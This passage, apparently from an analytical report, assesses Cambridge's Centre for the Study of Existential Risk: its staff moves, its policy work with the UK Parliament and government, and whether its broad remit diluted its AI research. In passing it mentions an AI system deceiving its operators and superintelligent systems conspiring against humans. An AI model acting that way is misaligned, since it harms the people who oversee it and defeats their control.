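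Whittlestone left because the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, recruited her as it grew from two founders to a team of six. In *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*, she spoke of a real opportunity to shape policy on extreme risks and AI. She seems to have valued working outside both government and industry. According to TIME, she hoped to stand apart from the many safety researchers whose industry jobs gave them conflicts of interest. GovAI's profile *Jess Whittlestone* lists her in the same job but is undated, so she could have moved again by 2026.

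In May 2024 the British government announced grants for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Avin joined the government's AI Safety Institute on secondment to lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield, the institute's research director, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A secondment temporarily takes some of a researcher's time away from their group, but it can also bring back contacts and a better idea of what officials need.

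The clearest case of a company hiring from this circle is Henry Shevlin, a philosopher and associate director of CFI who is not one of the five. He took a job at Google DeepMind from May 2026 to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and preparation for AGI. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* adds that he would keep teaching and doing research at Cambridge part-time. Shevlin is on the staff list in *AI*, CFI's page about AI:FAR, but was not on CSER's staff in January 2025. His hiring shows that AI companies want people from Cambridge, but not that they hired any of the five.

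Some of these researchers may have moved because grants ended, but the evidence is circumstantial. Templeton's second award ended in November 2022, and most of the centre's research posts were for a fixed term. According to his biography, Burden's old post was tied to a single project. If the money for Solid Foundations ran out in late 2024, he would have had to leave the centre's payroll, and his move to CFI would have been partly out of necessity. No public explanation of his departure confirms this.

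Lack of money is less likely to explain why Ó hÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone left. He had a senior position at CFI to fall back on, and she went to a job that clearly attracted her. But CFI's own ten-year Leverhulme grant dated from December 2015, so by 2026 the researchers who had moved there would also have needed new funders, unless the university had taken over their salaries.

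## Work with the UK Parliament and government

When Avin, one of the centre's researchers, joined a government AI programme on secondment, the centre's staff had spent about seven years trying to influence British policy, mostly through Parliament. Their best-known effort in Parliament, which was only partly about AI, began with two students.

### A parliamentary group for future generations

An All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and members of the House of Lords who share an interest. APPGs have no official status within Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intergenerational Inquiry APPG*. They can hold meetings, publish reports and question anyone who agrees to come. Unlike a select committee, which Parliament appoints to investigate a subject, they can't summon witnesses or expect a formal reply from the government. An APPG has influence only if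 its members use what they learn from it when they speak in debates, work on committees or talk to ministers.

In a paper for the journal *Futures*, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan looked at how British policymaking could represent people not yet born. They recommended an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) for future generations. Jones was a doctoral student at Cambridge and a research affiliate of the centre, whose researchers supervised the paper. Sam Hilton, who later ran the APPG's secretariat, writes in *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (2021) that Jones and another student, Tildy Stokes, founded the group in autumn 2017.

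The centre hosted the group's secretariat for the first year. At the launch, Rees called future generations "the ultimate unrepresented constituency", the centre reported. FDSD, a charity that works on democracy and sustainable development, traced the group's origins largely to the centre's research.

The centre claimed more credit for the group over time. In late 2018 it wrote that Cambridge students, mentored by its researchers, had set up the group. By February 2020 it said it had founded the group itself. The University of Cambridge later told the national research assessment that the centre's researchers had created it. Jones was an affiliate in 2017 and joined the staff in 2019, so the later versions are not false, but the 2018 version is the fairest. The assessment affects how much public money a university receives, which gives the university a reason to claim more credit.

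The group held five events in Parliament on managing technological risks. One, in July 2018, was about making AI safe. The speakers were Avin, Bostrom, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and Edward Felten, a former deputy chief technology officer at the White House. In January 2020 Rhodes and Des Browne, a former defence secretary, gave MPs a private briefing on coordinating the government's response to biological threats.

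Seventy-five parliamentarians had joined the APPG for Future Generations by August 2020. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, which recommends the group to donors, later put the number above 100. Joining commits a parliamentarian to very little, so the size of the membership is better evidence of goodwill than of influence.

By June 2022 the group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may have given the group more than it gave the centre.

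### Lord Bird's bill and the end of the group

The group's most concrete product was a draft law, the Future Generations Bill. John Bird, a member of the Lords who co-founded the magazine *The Big Issue*, became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and visited the centre the next month. A year later he launched a cross-party campaign for the bill. The centre's researchers advised on the drafting, and the text included some of the *Futures* paper's recommendations.

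Lord Bird said in a testimonial for the University of Cambridge that there would have been no campaign or draft bill without the centre's work. Testimonials tend to be favourable, but he was in a good position to know. Wales had already passed a law on the well-being of future generations in 2015, so the idea was not new. The centre can take credit for helping to bring it to Westminster, but there is no sign that Parliament passed the bill.

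Founders Pledge also credits the group with helping the MP Philippa Whitford draft a resolution for a similar bill in Scotland. The Scottish government later committed to placing a new duty on public bodies.

The secretariat eventually moved to the Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank that Hilton co-directed. APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat* still described an active group in April 2024. The general election that July brought in a new parliament, so every APPG had to hold an inaugural meeting, elect officers and register within 28 days, even if it had existed before, according to the form completed by the All-Party Parliamentary Health Group (2024).

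The group for future generations does not appear to have registered again. In a December 2025 retrospective, Sam Hilton described its aims and work in the past tense. It probably lapsed with the election, after nearly seven years. A group like this is easy to start, but it depends on a few parliamentarians and a small secretariat being willing to keep it going.

### Evidence to the Lords committee on AI

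The centre also gave evidence to parliamentary committees. In *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Beard (2017) answered the committee's questions on the centre's behalf, with help from Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin, Belfield and two outside colleagues. Beard argued that the committee should consider who would benefit from AI as well as how large the benefits would be. The evidence also covered catastrophic risks from future AI and the danger that a government might make those risks worse by trying to reduce them.

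The committee wrote in its April 2018 report that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed AI's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane", according to a passage quoted by the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network.

The centre did better with misuse. The committee cited the report on the malicious use of AI in a footnote two months after it came out. This shows that somebody on the committee or its staff read the report soon after publication, but not whether it changed a recommendation.

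Avin presented the same report to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government. The report also led to workshops on "epistemic security", which the centre organised with the Alan Turing Institute and the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The workshops looked at how advances in machine learning could change propaganda and information campaigns. A government laboratory shows more interest by helping to run workshops than a committee does by adding a footnote, but neither necessarily changes policy.

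The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists further submissions from AI:FAR and its colleagues. In 2019 they wrote to the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation about online targeting, and told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that officials should not automate value judgements. In 2020 Belfield, Avin and Amritha Jayanti advised the Commons Defence Committee on buying military technology.

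### Rees and the committee on extreme risks

Rees sits in the House of Lords as Lord Rees of Ludlow, which gives the centre access to Parliament that few research centres have. He called for a committee on how Britain assesses and plans for risks, and the Lords appointed one in October 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic had made the case for it obvious. Hilton wrote that the parliamentary group had pushed Parliament into this. Founders Pledge credits the group only with supporting Rees.

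The committee's twelve members included Rees and Browne, a visiting researcher at the centre. The committee's special adviser, the disaster researcher David Alexander, had visited the centre in 2018.

Avin and colleagues sent written evidence, and the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning questioned Beard and CFI's Stephen Cave in person about risks from technology. They had plenty of competition. The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses before it published the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Much of the report fits the centre's advice:

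| Subject | The centre's advice | The committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Connected risks | Study how hazards interact with society instead of taking them one at a time | The official assessment misses interconnected and cascading risks |
| Unlikely disasters | Make sure the official process can handle global catastrophes | The process is biased against unlikely risks with large effects |
| Resilience | Strengthen systems that several dangers threaten, such as food and power | Move from forecasting separate risks to general preparedness |
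| Openness | Scan for new risks regularly and transparently | The government keeps too much secret |
| AI | Seek international limits on military AI and help to set norms for governing AI | New technologies have made malicious use a greater threat |

The committee came closest to the centre's advice on connected risks, a main focus of the centre's research. But others stressed these risks too. When the committee described extreme risks as systemic and likely to cascade, it cited Lord Harris, Professor Brian Collins and the Warwick Manufacturing Group. It followed the centre's advice least closely on AI, where that advice was much more specific.

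The committee also used a much lower threshold for "extreme" than the tenth of humanity in the centre's evidence. Its definition included regional events that would do widespread damage and prevent the government from achieving its strategic objectives. One of its case studies was a local emergency at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire, where a dam above a town nearly failed in 2019.

Rees co-founded the centre and sat on the committee, which makes the centre's influence both more likely and harder to measure. He had long warned about extreme risks and could press his views at the committee's meetings. The other members might have reached the same conclusions without the centre's evidence, in which case Rees would deserve much more of the credit than the centre's research.

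In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with "the spirit" of the report, wording that did not commit them to any particular recommendation. The centre had addressed the government more directly in September 2021, when Maas, Cooke and colleagues submitted *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (2021) to the Cabinet Office's consultation on a national resilience strategy.

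Founders Pledge also points out that the government promised to review its methods of risk assessment after the parliamentary group published a paper on them. Thirty-two parliamentarians came to the launch. But the government would have needed to review its methods after Covid-19 even without the paper, because its risk register had estimated that a new infectious disease other than flu might cause up to 100 deaths in Britain.

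### The AI proposals in *Future Proof*

While the committee was still hearing witnesses, the think tank CLTR published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), which set out what the government should do about extreme risks over the next twelve months. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran CLTR and were research affiliates of the Cambridge centre. Toby Ord was a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute.

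Several of the detailed proposals came from people at the centre. Whittlestone, who had not yet left for CLTR, contributed to the AI section with Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of the Future of Humanity Institute. Belfield contributed the section on research funding, and Hilton, another affiliate, the one on risk management. Their proposals on AI were:

| Proposal | Estimated cost per year |
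|---|---|
| Track progress in AI and its effects on society | £600,000 |
| Bring more technical AI experts into government and Parliament | £1.5 million |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications | Not given |
| Stress-test AI systems throughout their working lives | £200,000 |
| Change the official definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Not given |
| Provide free computing power for AI safety and socially useful research | £35 million |
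| Spend more on AI safety research | Not given |
| Create a safety authority for defence software | £5 million |

The costed proposals come to £42.3 million a year, more than four-fifths of it for computing power. Brundage and colleagues had already recommended computing power for academics in 2020. Belfield added that universities' lack of computing power pushed research towards short-term aims instead of safety.

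The proposal on weapons concerned the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous system, which required the system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No existing system could do this. A drone that found and attacked targets by itself might fall outside the definition, so Britain could renounce autonomous weapons and still build such a drone.

The government published its National AI Strategy three months later, in September 2021. It said it took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence with the wrong goals, and promised to look at how much computing power the country needed. Both are consistent with *Future Proof*, but the strategy was mainly a plan for economic growth and wider use of AI. Officials were also already writing the strategy when *Future Proof* came out, so the report had little time to influence it.

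Later policy came closer to several of the proposals. From 2023 the government built the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to AI supercomputers. The AI Security Institute now tracks what advanced models can do, on a far larger scale than £600,000 a year would have paid for. The Ministry of Defence promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy to keep nuclear weapons under human political control. This is weaker than keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether, because a human could give the final order after relying on an AI system's warning of an attack.

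Others had made some of the same proposals. Ord and colleagues noted that the United States was already exploring shared computing power for researchers, and that an American commission had urged that only humans be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave ministers a much stronger reason to spend money on AI than any think tank could. The proposals were sensible and early, but they probably did not cause what followed.

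### The AI Safety Summit and the institute

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. For the summit, officials prepared *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on the most advanced AI systems, and thanked eight expert reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano. None of the eight came from the centre. The panel was a small part of the preparations, so the centre's staff could still have advised officials privately or attended the summit.

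The government set up the AI Safety Institute at about the same time and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Avin's secondment there in 2024 is the centre's clearest contribution, but the institute already existed when he joined, so this is not evidence that the centre helped create it.

Whittlestone also kept advising Parliament after she left Cambridge. In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, she and her co-authors told a Commons committee that Britain might need regulation that covered several sectors and anticipated future risks. She drew on what she had learned at Cambridge, but this was her new employer's work.

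Official attitudes to superintelligence had changed greatly by December 2025, when the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked about the risks. She said that there was considerable debate but that the possibility of superintelligent AI "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament, and she gave the AI Security Institute the job of building up the evidence. Less than eight years earlier, the Lords committee had called AI's real risks mundane. The centre was ahead of official opinion, since it had argued in 2017 for taking catastrophic risks seriously. But AI systems had become far more capable since then, which is a simpler explanation for the change than the centre's influence.

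### Placements and military exercises

Physics Today reported in 2026 that researchers from the centre had worked inside government agencies to explain research on risk reduction to civil servants and policymakers, in fields such as arms control and online regulation. Such placements may be more useful than further written submissions, because an official who is writing a rule can ask the researcher questions that no published paper answers.

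The centre also took part in role-playing exercises with military leaders. Amadae wanted them to see how easily their decisions could make a conflict more likely, and was struck by "how easy it was to convince them to buy more types of weapons". This is worrying, although people spend imaginary money more freely than real money. To be a success, such an exercise would have to change what these leaders do in their jobs.

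Amadae did not name the agencies, countries or dates, so some of the work may not have been British. She also did not say that the exercises involved AI. The centre had earlier links with the British military. In December 2019 Avin, Belfield and two colleagues spoke at the annual conference of the Ministry of Defence's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre.

### Grading the evidence

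Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, recognised the basic problem with claims of influence, which is that there is no benefit in pushing for something that would have happened anyway. The evidence for the centre's influence can be graded by how well it deals with this problem:

| Strength of evidence | Case | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Documented adoption | The parliamentary group and Lord Bird's draft bill | The centre's researchers proposed the group, and Lord Bird confirmed their part in the bill |
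| Documented participation | Avin's secondment and the workshops with the defence laboratory | Government bodies worked with the centre's staff, but the effect on policy is unknown |
| Probable contribution | The creation of the Lords committee on risk | Rees asked for it, though the pandemic made it much easier to get |
| Documented attention | The footnote in the Lords report on AI | The committee knew the work but may not have acted on it |
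| Reported by the centre, with few details | Government placements and military exercises | The agencies, countries and dates are not public |
| Similar ideas, no proven link | The Lords report on risk, public computing power and the tracking of AI progress | Other people gave the same advice |
| Coincidence in time | The 2023 summit and the government's later view of superintelligence | The centre had raised the issues earlier, but better explanations exist |

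The only documented cases of the centre's proposals being adopted are in Parliament, and they concern future generations in general. On AI, the best evidence of influence is that the government temporarily took on one of the centre's researchers. None of these cases shows that ministers adopted an AI proposal because the centre had made it.

The grading probably favours Parliament, because committees publish their evidence and groups advertise their events, while civil servants rarely explain where they got an idea. For example, if Avin persuaded a colleague at the institute to drop a bad plan, only the two of them may know about it.

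## Did the wider mandate strengthen or dilute the AI work?

The centre's influence on officials is hard to trace, but counting its researchers and papers helps to test the complaint that its interest in pandemics, climate and volcanoes weakened its work on AI.

A fall in AI's share of the centre's work would not by itself prove that the wider mandate diluted the AI work. If a centre with 12 researchers, four of them working on AI, hires ten volcanologists, AI's share drops from a third to less than a fifth, but the same four people are still doing the same work. The new researchers dilute that work only if they take money, supervision or attention that it would otherwise have had.

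### Counting the people

In this count, an AI researcher is someone whose job or published work was mainly about AI. Directors and project managers count if they had a research or academic role, but administrators do not. Anyone who also worked for CFI or in the joint AI:FAR programme counts as shared.

In its November 2018 report, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk named 12 people who fit the rule. Avin, Liu and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked mainly on AI. So did Belfield, although he is a borderline case because he also managed projects.

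In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) counted about 23 researchers and six support staff on the centre's website, close to the "about 30" staff in the centre's job advertisement that summer. By then the centre had six or seven AI researchers: Avin, Belfield, Burden, Maas, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and possibly Liu.

In January 2025 CSER listed 18 full-time staff, five of them administrators. Of the other 13, only Avin and Belfield clearly worked mainly on AI, and Avin had recently been on secondment to the government.

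The result depends heavily on how shared staff count. In the "half" column, a shared person counts as half a researcher in both the AI figure and the total:

| Date | Researchers | AI researchers | AI share, shared staff in full | Shared staff by half | Shared staff left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 12 | 4 | 33% | 24% | 11% |
| June 2021 | About 23 | 6 | 26% | 15% | 0% |
| January 2025 | 13 | 2 | 15% | 8% | 0% |

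The 2018 row assumes that Avin, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh already worked for both centres, as they did by 2020.

Leaving out shared staff gives an absurd result for 2021, when the centre was producing a lot of AI research. Counting them in full credits CSER with time that CFI may have paid for. Counting each as half is probably fairest, but AI's share falls between 2018 and 2021 under all three methods.

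The number of AI researchers rose from four to six over the same period. The centre grew faster in other subjects, but without cutting AI. The number of AI researchers fell to two between 2021 and 2025.

These numbers are small enough for one mistake to matter. The 2025 list gives job titles but not subjects, and the main subjects of five people on it (Jessica Bland, Maurice Chiodo, Tom Hobson, Kennedy Mbeva and Jacob Nyokabi) are uncertain. If one of them worked mainly on AI, the share would be 23 per cent, close to the figure for 2021. If two did, the share would not have fallen, though the Centre would still have two fewer AI researchers than in 2021.

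In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity listed 53 people across its centres and central staff. Only Avin clearly had a post at CSER and worked mainly on AI, so the count for 2026 is at least one. A looser definition would add Torres-Ruesta, whose project is about using AI in epidemics.

The centre could also get help from people it did not employ. In January 2025 it had 26 research affiliates, and at least six of them had worked on AI, including Allan Dafoe and David Krueger. An affiliate may give advice or help write a paper, but most have their main job elsewhere, so six affiliates contribute much less to the centre than six members of staff.

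### Counting the papers

By the same rule, a paper counts if AI is its main subject. A bibliography of existential risk that the centre compiled with help from machine learning does not count, because it used AI only to sort the entries.

The centre's reports for late 2019 to September 2020 list 22 peer-reviewed papers:

| Period | Papers | On AI | Subjects of the AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 to February 2020 | 6 | 1 | When to publish risky AI research |
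| January to June 2020 | 7 | At least 4 | Activism by AI workers; role-playing games; AI ethics; whether to centralise AI governance |
| May to September 2020 | 9 | 4 | Cooperation between cultures; AI in a crisis; kinds of AI; degrees of generality |

At least nine of the 22 papers, or 41 per cent, were about AI. That is higher than the share of staff who worked on AI, partly because people who worked on other risks also helped write AI papers.

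All four AI papers that CSER reported for the summer of 2020 had an author from CFI. AI papers make up 44 per cent of that period's nine papers if these four are counted in full, 29 per cent if each counts as half a paper, and zero if they are excluded. CFI's contribution was therefore as important to the papers as to the staff.

AI had been less prominent in 2018, when Adrian Currie, a researcher at the centre, edited a special issue of the journal *Futures* on catastrophic risk. Three of the issue's 15 papers were by the centre's researchers, and none of the other 12 was mainly about AI. The centre took on more people in other fields between the special issue and the summer of 2020, so it is hard to argue that those hires were crowding out AI papers in 2018.

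### Technical depth

Counting papers gives a short comment the same weight as a new way of testing AI. CSER's web page on AI gives a better idea of depth, because it lists 35 papers and reports with their authors. But the list is broad, and includes a paper on a telescope that photographs black holes and two on animal brains. Without these three and four others that are not mainly about AI, 28 remain.

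Thirteen of the 28 are technical in a broad sense, meaning they propose ways to measure, classify or build AI systems, or to track progress in AI. The rest deal with governance, ethics and misuse. Almost half is a respectable share for a centre that began with philosophers and social scientists.

But Hernández-Orallo co-wrote 12 of the 13. The exception is a paper by Burden and four colleagues on making machine learning safer for treating sepsis. The centre had technical depth, but most of it came from one person, whose main posts were in Valencia and later at CFI.

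Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote 20 of the 28 works, both technical and non-technical. While he ran the whole centre, he was also responsible for its budget, staff and research on other risks. These demands on his time are probably the most plausible way the wider mandate could have held back the AI work, since a centre can hire more researchers to study other risks more easily than it can give its senior AI researcher more time.

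### What outside reviewers thought

Riedel and Deibel counted citations of research from 2016 to 2020 and ranked the centre third among organisations working on "meta" AI safety, which roughly means strategy and governance rather than technical research. The centre reported that Ó hÉigeartaigh said in late 2021 that one of its papers had passed 500 citations, but it did not name the paper. Third place is impressive for a centre with about half a dozen AI researchers, but some of its reports had dozens of authors from other organisations, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Cambridge.

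The fullest outside assessments came from a reviewer who posts on the EA Forum as Larks. Each year from 2016 to 2021, Larks read papers from organisations working on AI safety, compared them with the organisations' budgets, and advised readers on where to donate.

The first review, in December 2016, was critical. The centre had held many events but had no published research on its website, which the reviewer found "somewhat disappointing" after several years. The centre replied that papers were going through peer review. The reviewer gave the centre much of the credit for winning the grant that created CFI, but asked whether a second centre in the same city could hire if the first was struggling to.

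A year later, Larks had papers from the centre to review. Larks thought Liu's work on decision theory was valuable for AI safety, but noticed that two of the papers did not mention the centre's support. In the conclusion, Larks was more impressed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that also studied several risks and had spent about $117,000 that year, compared with the centre's roughly £750,000 a year.

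The complaint about breadth appeared in 2018, when the reviewer welcomed an increase in publications but described a "somewhat eclectic group of research topics, which I worry may reduce their effectiveness". The 2019 review repeated this in almost the same words. The reviewer also thought the report on malicious use hardly covered existential risk and was useful mainly for building credibility.

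In 2020 the reviewer dropped the complaint and singled out the hiring of three AI researchers, Burden, Whittlestone and Maas. The 2021 review called a paper by Hua and Belfield on competition law and AI "excellent". It also agreed with Sempere that many of the centre's researchers were not really focused on the long-term future.

Sempere reached that view by skimming the past research of everyone on the centre's website. He judged that about five researchers did work that matched his priorities, was unsure about four, and called about 14 "unaligned or unproductive". He did not say who was in which group. The five may not all have worked on AI, because someone who cares about the long-term future might also value work on engineered pandemics. Sempere labelled the section an "unmitigated inside view" and reported that commenters had found it almost unfairly subjective.

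He applied the same judgement when he assessed the parliamentary group for future generations. He liked its work but was hesitant about its closeness to the centre, and would have preferred most of its advisers to come from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Both reviewers were asking how much good an extra donation would do, not whether breadth harmed the AI work. If the centre's spending was split between research areas in proportion to their staff numbers in 2021, about £26 of a £100 general donation would have gone to AI research. Someone who cared only about AI could reasonably have given to a specialist group instead, even if the centre's AI researchers were doing better than ever.

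The annual reviews also gave little weight to the centre's work outside academic journals. The reviewer doubted that politicians could help much with AI safety and was reluctant to reward anyone for holding workshops. The 2017 review included a warning that readers who cared about other risks might judge the centre differently.

Larks's reviews had no 2022 edition. Eevee (2023) asked in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* why nobody assessed such organisations regularly. Larks replied that the reviews had become a huge and somewhat painful job, and that it was never clear how many people they helped. The best outside evidence therefore ends shortly before the number of AI researchers at the centre fell.

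### The case for breadth

Daniel Holz, a physicist who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, gives a clear argument for studying AI alongside other dangers. He told Physics Today that people who worry about AI usually worry about "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command, infrastructure, cyberattacks or disinformation. An AI specialist who knows how often a warning system makes mistakes may not know how a general would respond to a false alarm.

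In the same article, Amadae also argued that a government that prepares for one kind of disaster may be better prepared for others, because several kinds could leave people short of food. This is a good reason to have a centre for many risks, but a weaker reason to include AI, because storing food would not stop an AI system from deceiving the people who run it.

Jo Jiao, a student who helped start an AI safety group at Holz's laboratory, divided the risks of AI into misuse by people and superintelligent systems that might conspire against humans. Knowledge of biology or war is very useful for studying misuse, but researchers studying superintelligent systems mostly need to understand AI itself, and Holz's argument has much less force there. Holz and Amadae also run centres that cover many risks, so they would be expected to favour breadth.

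The centre's record supports them on misuse and on links between dangers. In September 2018 Avin led a workshop called "Plutonium, Silicon and Carbon", on how advances in AI might affect the security of computers that control nuclear weapons. The workshop needed experts in nuclear weapons, computer security and machine learning, and it strengthened the centre's links with the United Nations' disarmament research institute. An AI group could have invited the same experts but would have been less likely to know them already.

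People also moved between subjects. In 2018 the centre hired Kemp, whose background was in international relations and climate negotiations, to work on foresight. He became the first author of a proposal for international AI governance, written with Belfield, Maas, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Experience of climate talks among nearly 200 governments is useful for designing an AI agreement. The staff count does not include this contribution because Kemp does not count as an AI researcher.

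The wider mandate may also have helped the centre reach governments. In 2018 the centre, CFI and a foresight unit in the Singaporean prime minister's office ran joint workshops on existential risk, foresight and AI. Officials who came for help with long-term planning also heard about AI. But an interest in AI could be enough to gain access. In May 2018 a joint team from the two Cambridge centres led the track on trust in AI, one of four at the United Nations' AI for Good summit.

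There is also a financial argument for the wider mandate. A centre that depends on one donor for AI research has to dismiss people if the donor loses interest, whereas a centre with several subjects can look for money in more places. Some of that money also goes to AI. In early 2020 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was recruiting up to four researchers from "any relevant field", with a grant that ran until August 2024. Whittlestone and Maas joined that year, and if they took two of those posts, general funding for existential risk directly paid for more AI research.

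### The case for focus

The best argument for a narrower focus is the centre's dependence on Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo. Junior researchers need someone senior to suggest problems, read drafts and introduce them to people in the field. They get less of that help if the same person also has to find money for climate research and appoint a biologist, and covering more subjects does not produce more senior AI researchers.

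The centre also spread its engagement with outsiders thinly. In the four months before its February 2020 report, its staff had dealings with Google, DeepMind, the Singaporean government, the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion and the British defence ministry's think tank. Each contact may have been worthwhile, but that is a lot of relationships for a team of that size to maintain, and an AI company may want to talk every month.

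According to the centre's account of its tenth-anniversary panel, Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged a trade-off between influencing policy and ordinary academic work such as writing and teaching. He expected some researchers to specialise in one or the other. The master's degree has since pushed the centre towards teaching. None of the five research and teaching posts the university advertised for it in 2024 and 2026 was specifically for AI.

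The planned doctoral programme will take its first students in the autumn of 2027, according to Physics Today. Avin is the only clear AI specialist on the staff, so the centre could supervise very few theses on AI without help from CFI.

AI also changes much faster than most of the centre's other subjects, such as volcanoes. An AI researcher who spends a year teaching may return to find that the models have changed, the companies have new safety policies, and the law uses a different threshold. The 2024 paper on computing power needed substantial qualification within three years.

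The centre's public account of AI is a small sign of the problem. CSER's page still says that most current systems are "narrow", designed for one kind of task, and uses the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero as its example of progress, even though it also lists papers on general-purpose language models. Busy research groups often update their web pages last, so this is weak evidence about the research, but officials and students may well read the page before any of the papers.

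The strength of the case for focusing on AI depends partly on what the centre would have done instead. If it had dropped every other subject in 2018, it probably would not have had three times as many AI researchers, because funders had given much of the money for other work.

### Other explanations for the decline

By these counts, the number of AI staff fell between June 2021 and January 2025. The wider mandate is one possible cause, and the existence of CFI is another. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* lists three centres, two of which are devoted to AI: CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which studies ways to combine human and machine intelligence. A new AI researcher in Cambridge would naturally join one of those two.

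Four of the six AI researchers from 2021 had left CSER's staff by January 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden moved to CFI, Whittlestone went to a think tank, and Maas remained only as a research affiliate. Along with the two who stayed at CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden were still working on AI in Cambridge, so the research there lost two of the six.

Fixed-term funding probably explains much of the rest. In 2021 the centre expected all its existing grants to end by mid-2024. The number of researchers then fell from about 23 to 13. By this count, those working on subjects other than AI fell from 17 to 11, or about 35 per cent. If the AI group had shrunk at the same rate, it would have had about four researchers left, but it had two, and two others had moved to CFI.

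The numbers are so small that reclassifying one person would break the match. Still, it is unlikely that other subjects simply replaced AI, because most of them were shrinking too. If climate or biology had displaced AI, their numbers should have held steady or grown.

Competition from outside Cambridge also played a part. At the anniversary panel, Rees mentioned new British institutions such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute as a sign that AI was getting more attention and money. These institutions could also hire people who might otherwise have come to the centre. Policy work drew staff away too, as Whittlestone's departure and Avin's secondment show. There is less evidence that AI companies hired the centre's staff, since none of the six is known to have joined one directly. Companies may still have hired people who would have applied to the centre, but staff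 lists would not show this.

The evidence for dilution is stronger after January 2025. By then the departures had happened, and the centre could have used new posts to rebuild its AI team. It hired for teaching, health and the environment instead, with Torres-Ruesta's project as a partial exception. However, funding and the degree shaped that choice, and the directors may have thought it wasteful to rebuild what CFI already had next door.

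### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was the nearest thing the Cambridge centre had to a rival. It opened in 2005, ten years before the centre made its first research hire, and in its later years it concentrated more on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to the institute of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on its hiring enough people. The Cambridge centre spent £801,000 in 2018–19.

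Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. Its money and strong reputation in AI did not make up for its bad relationship with the university. The Cambridge centre, with far less money, has since gained a master's degree and an endowed professorship.

The end of the Oxford institute is weak evidence that breadth is safer than focus. It is only one case, and the institute was broad too, with researchers working on biotechnology, human enhancement and the absence of visible alien civilisations as well as AI. It also had a different host, director and history of disputes, any of which might matter more than its choice of subjects. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which was once part of the institute, outlived it as a separate organisation with a much narrower focus.
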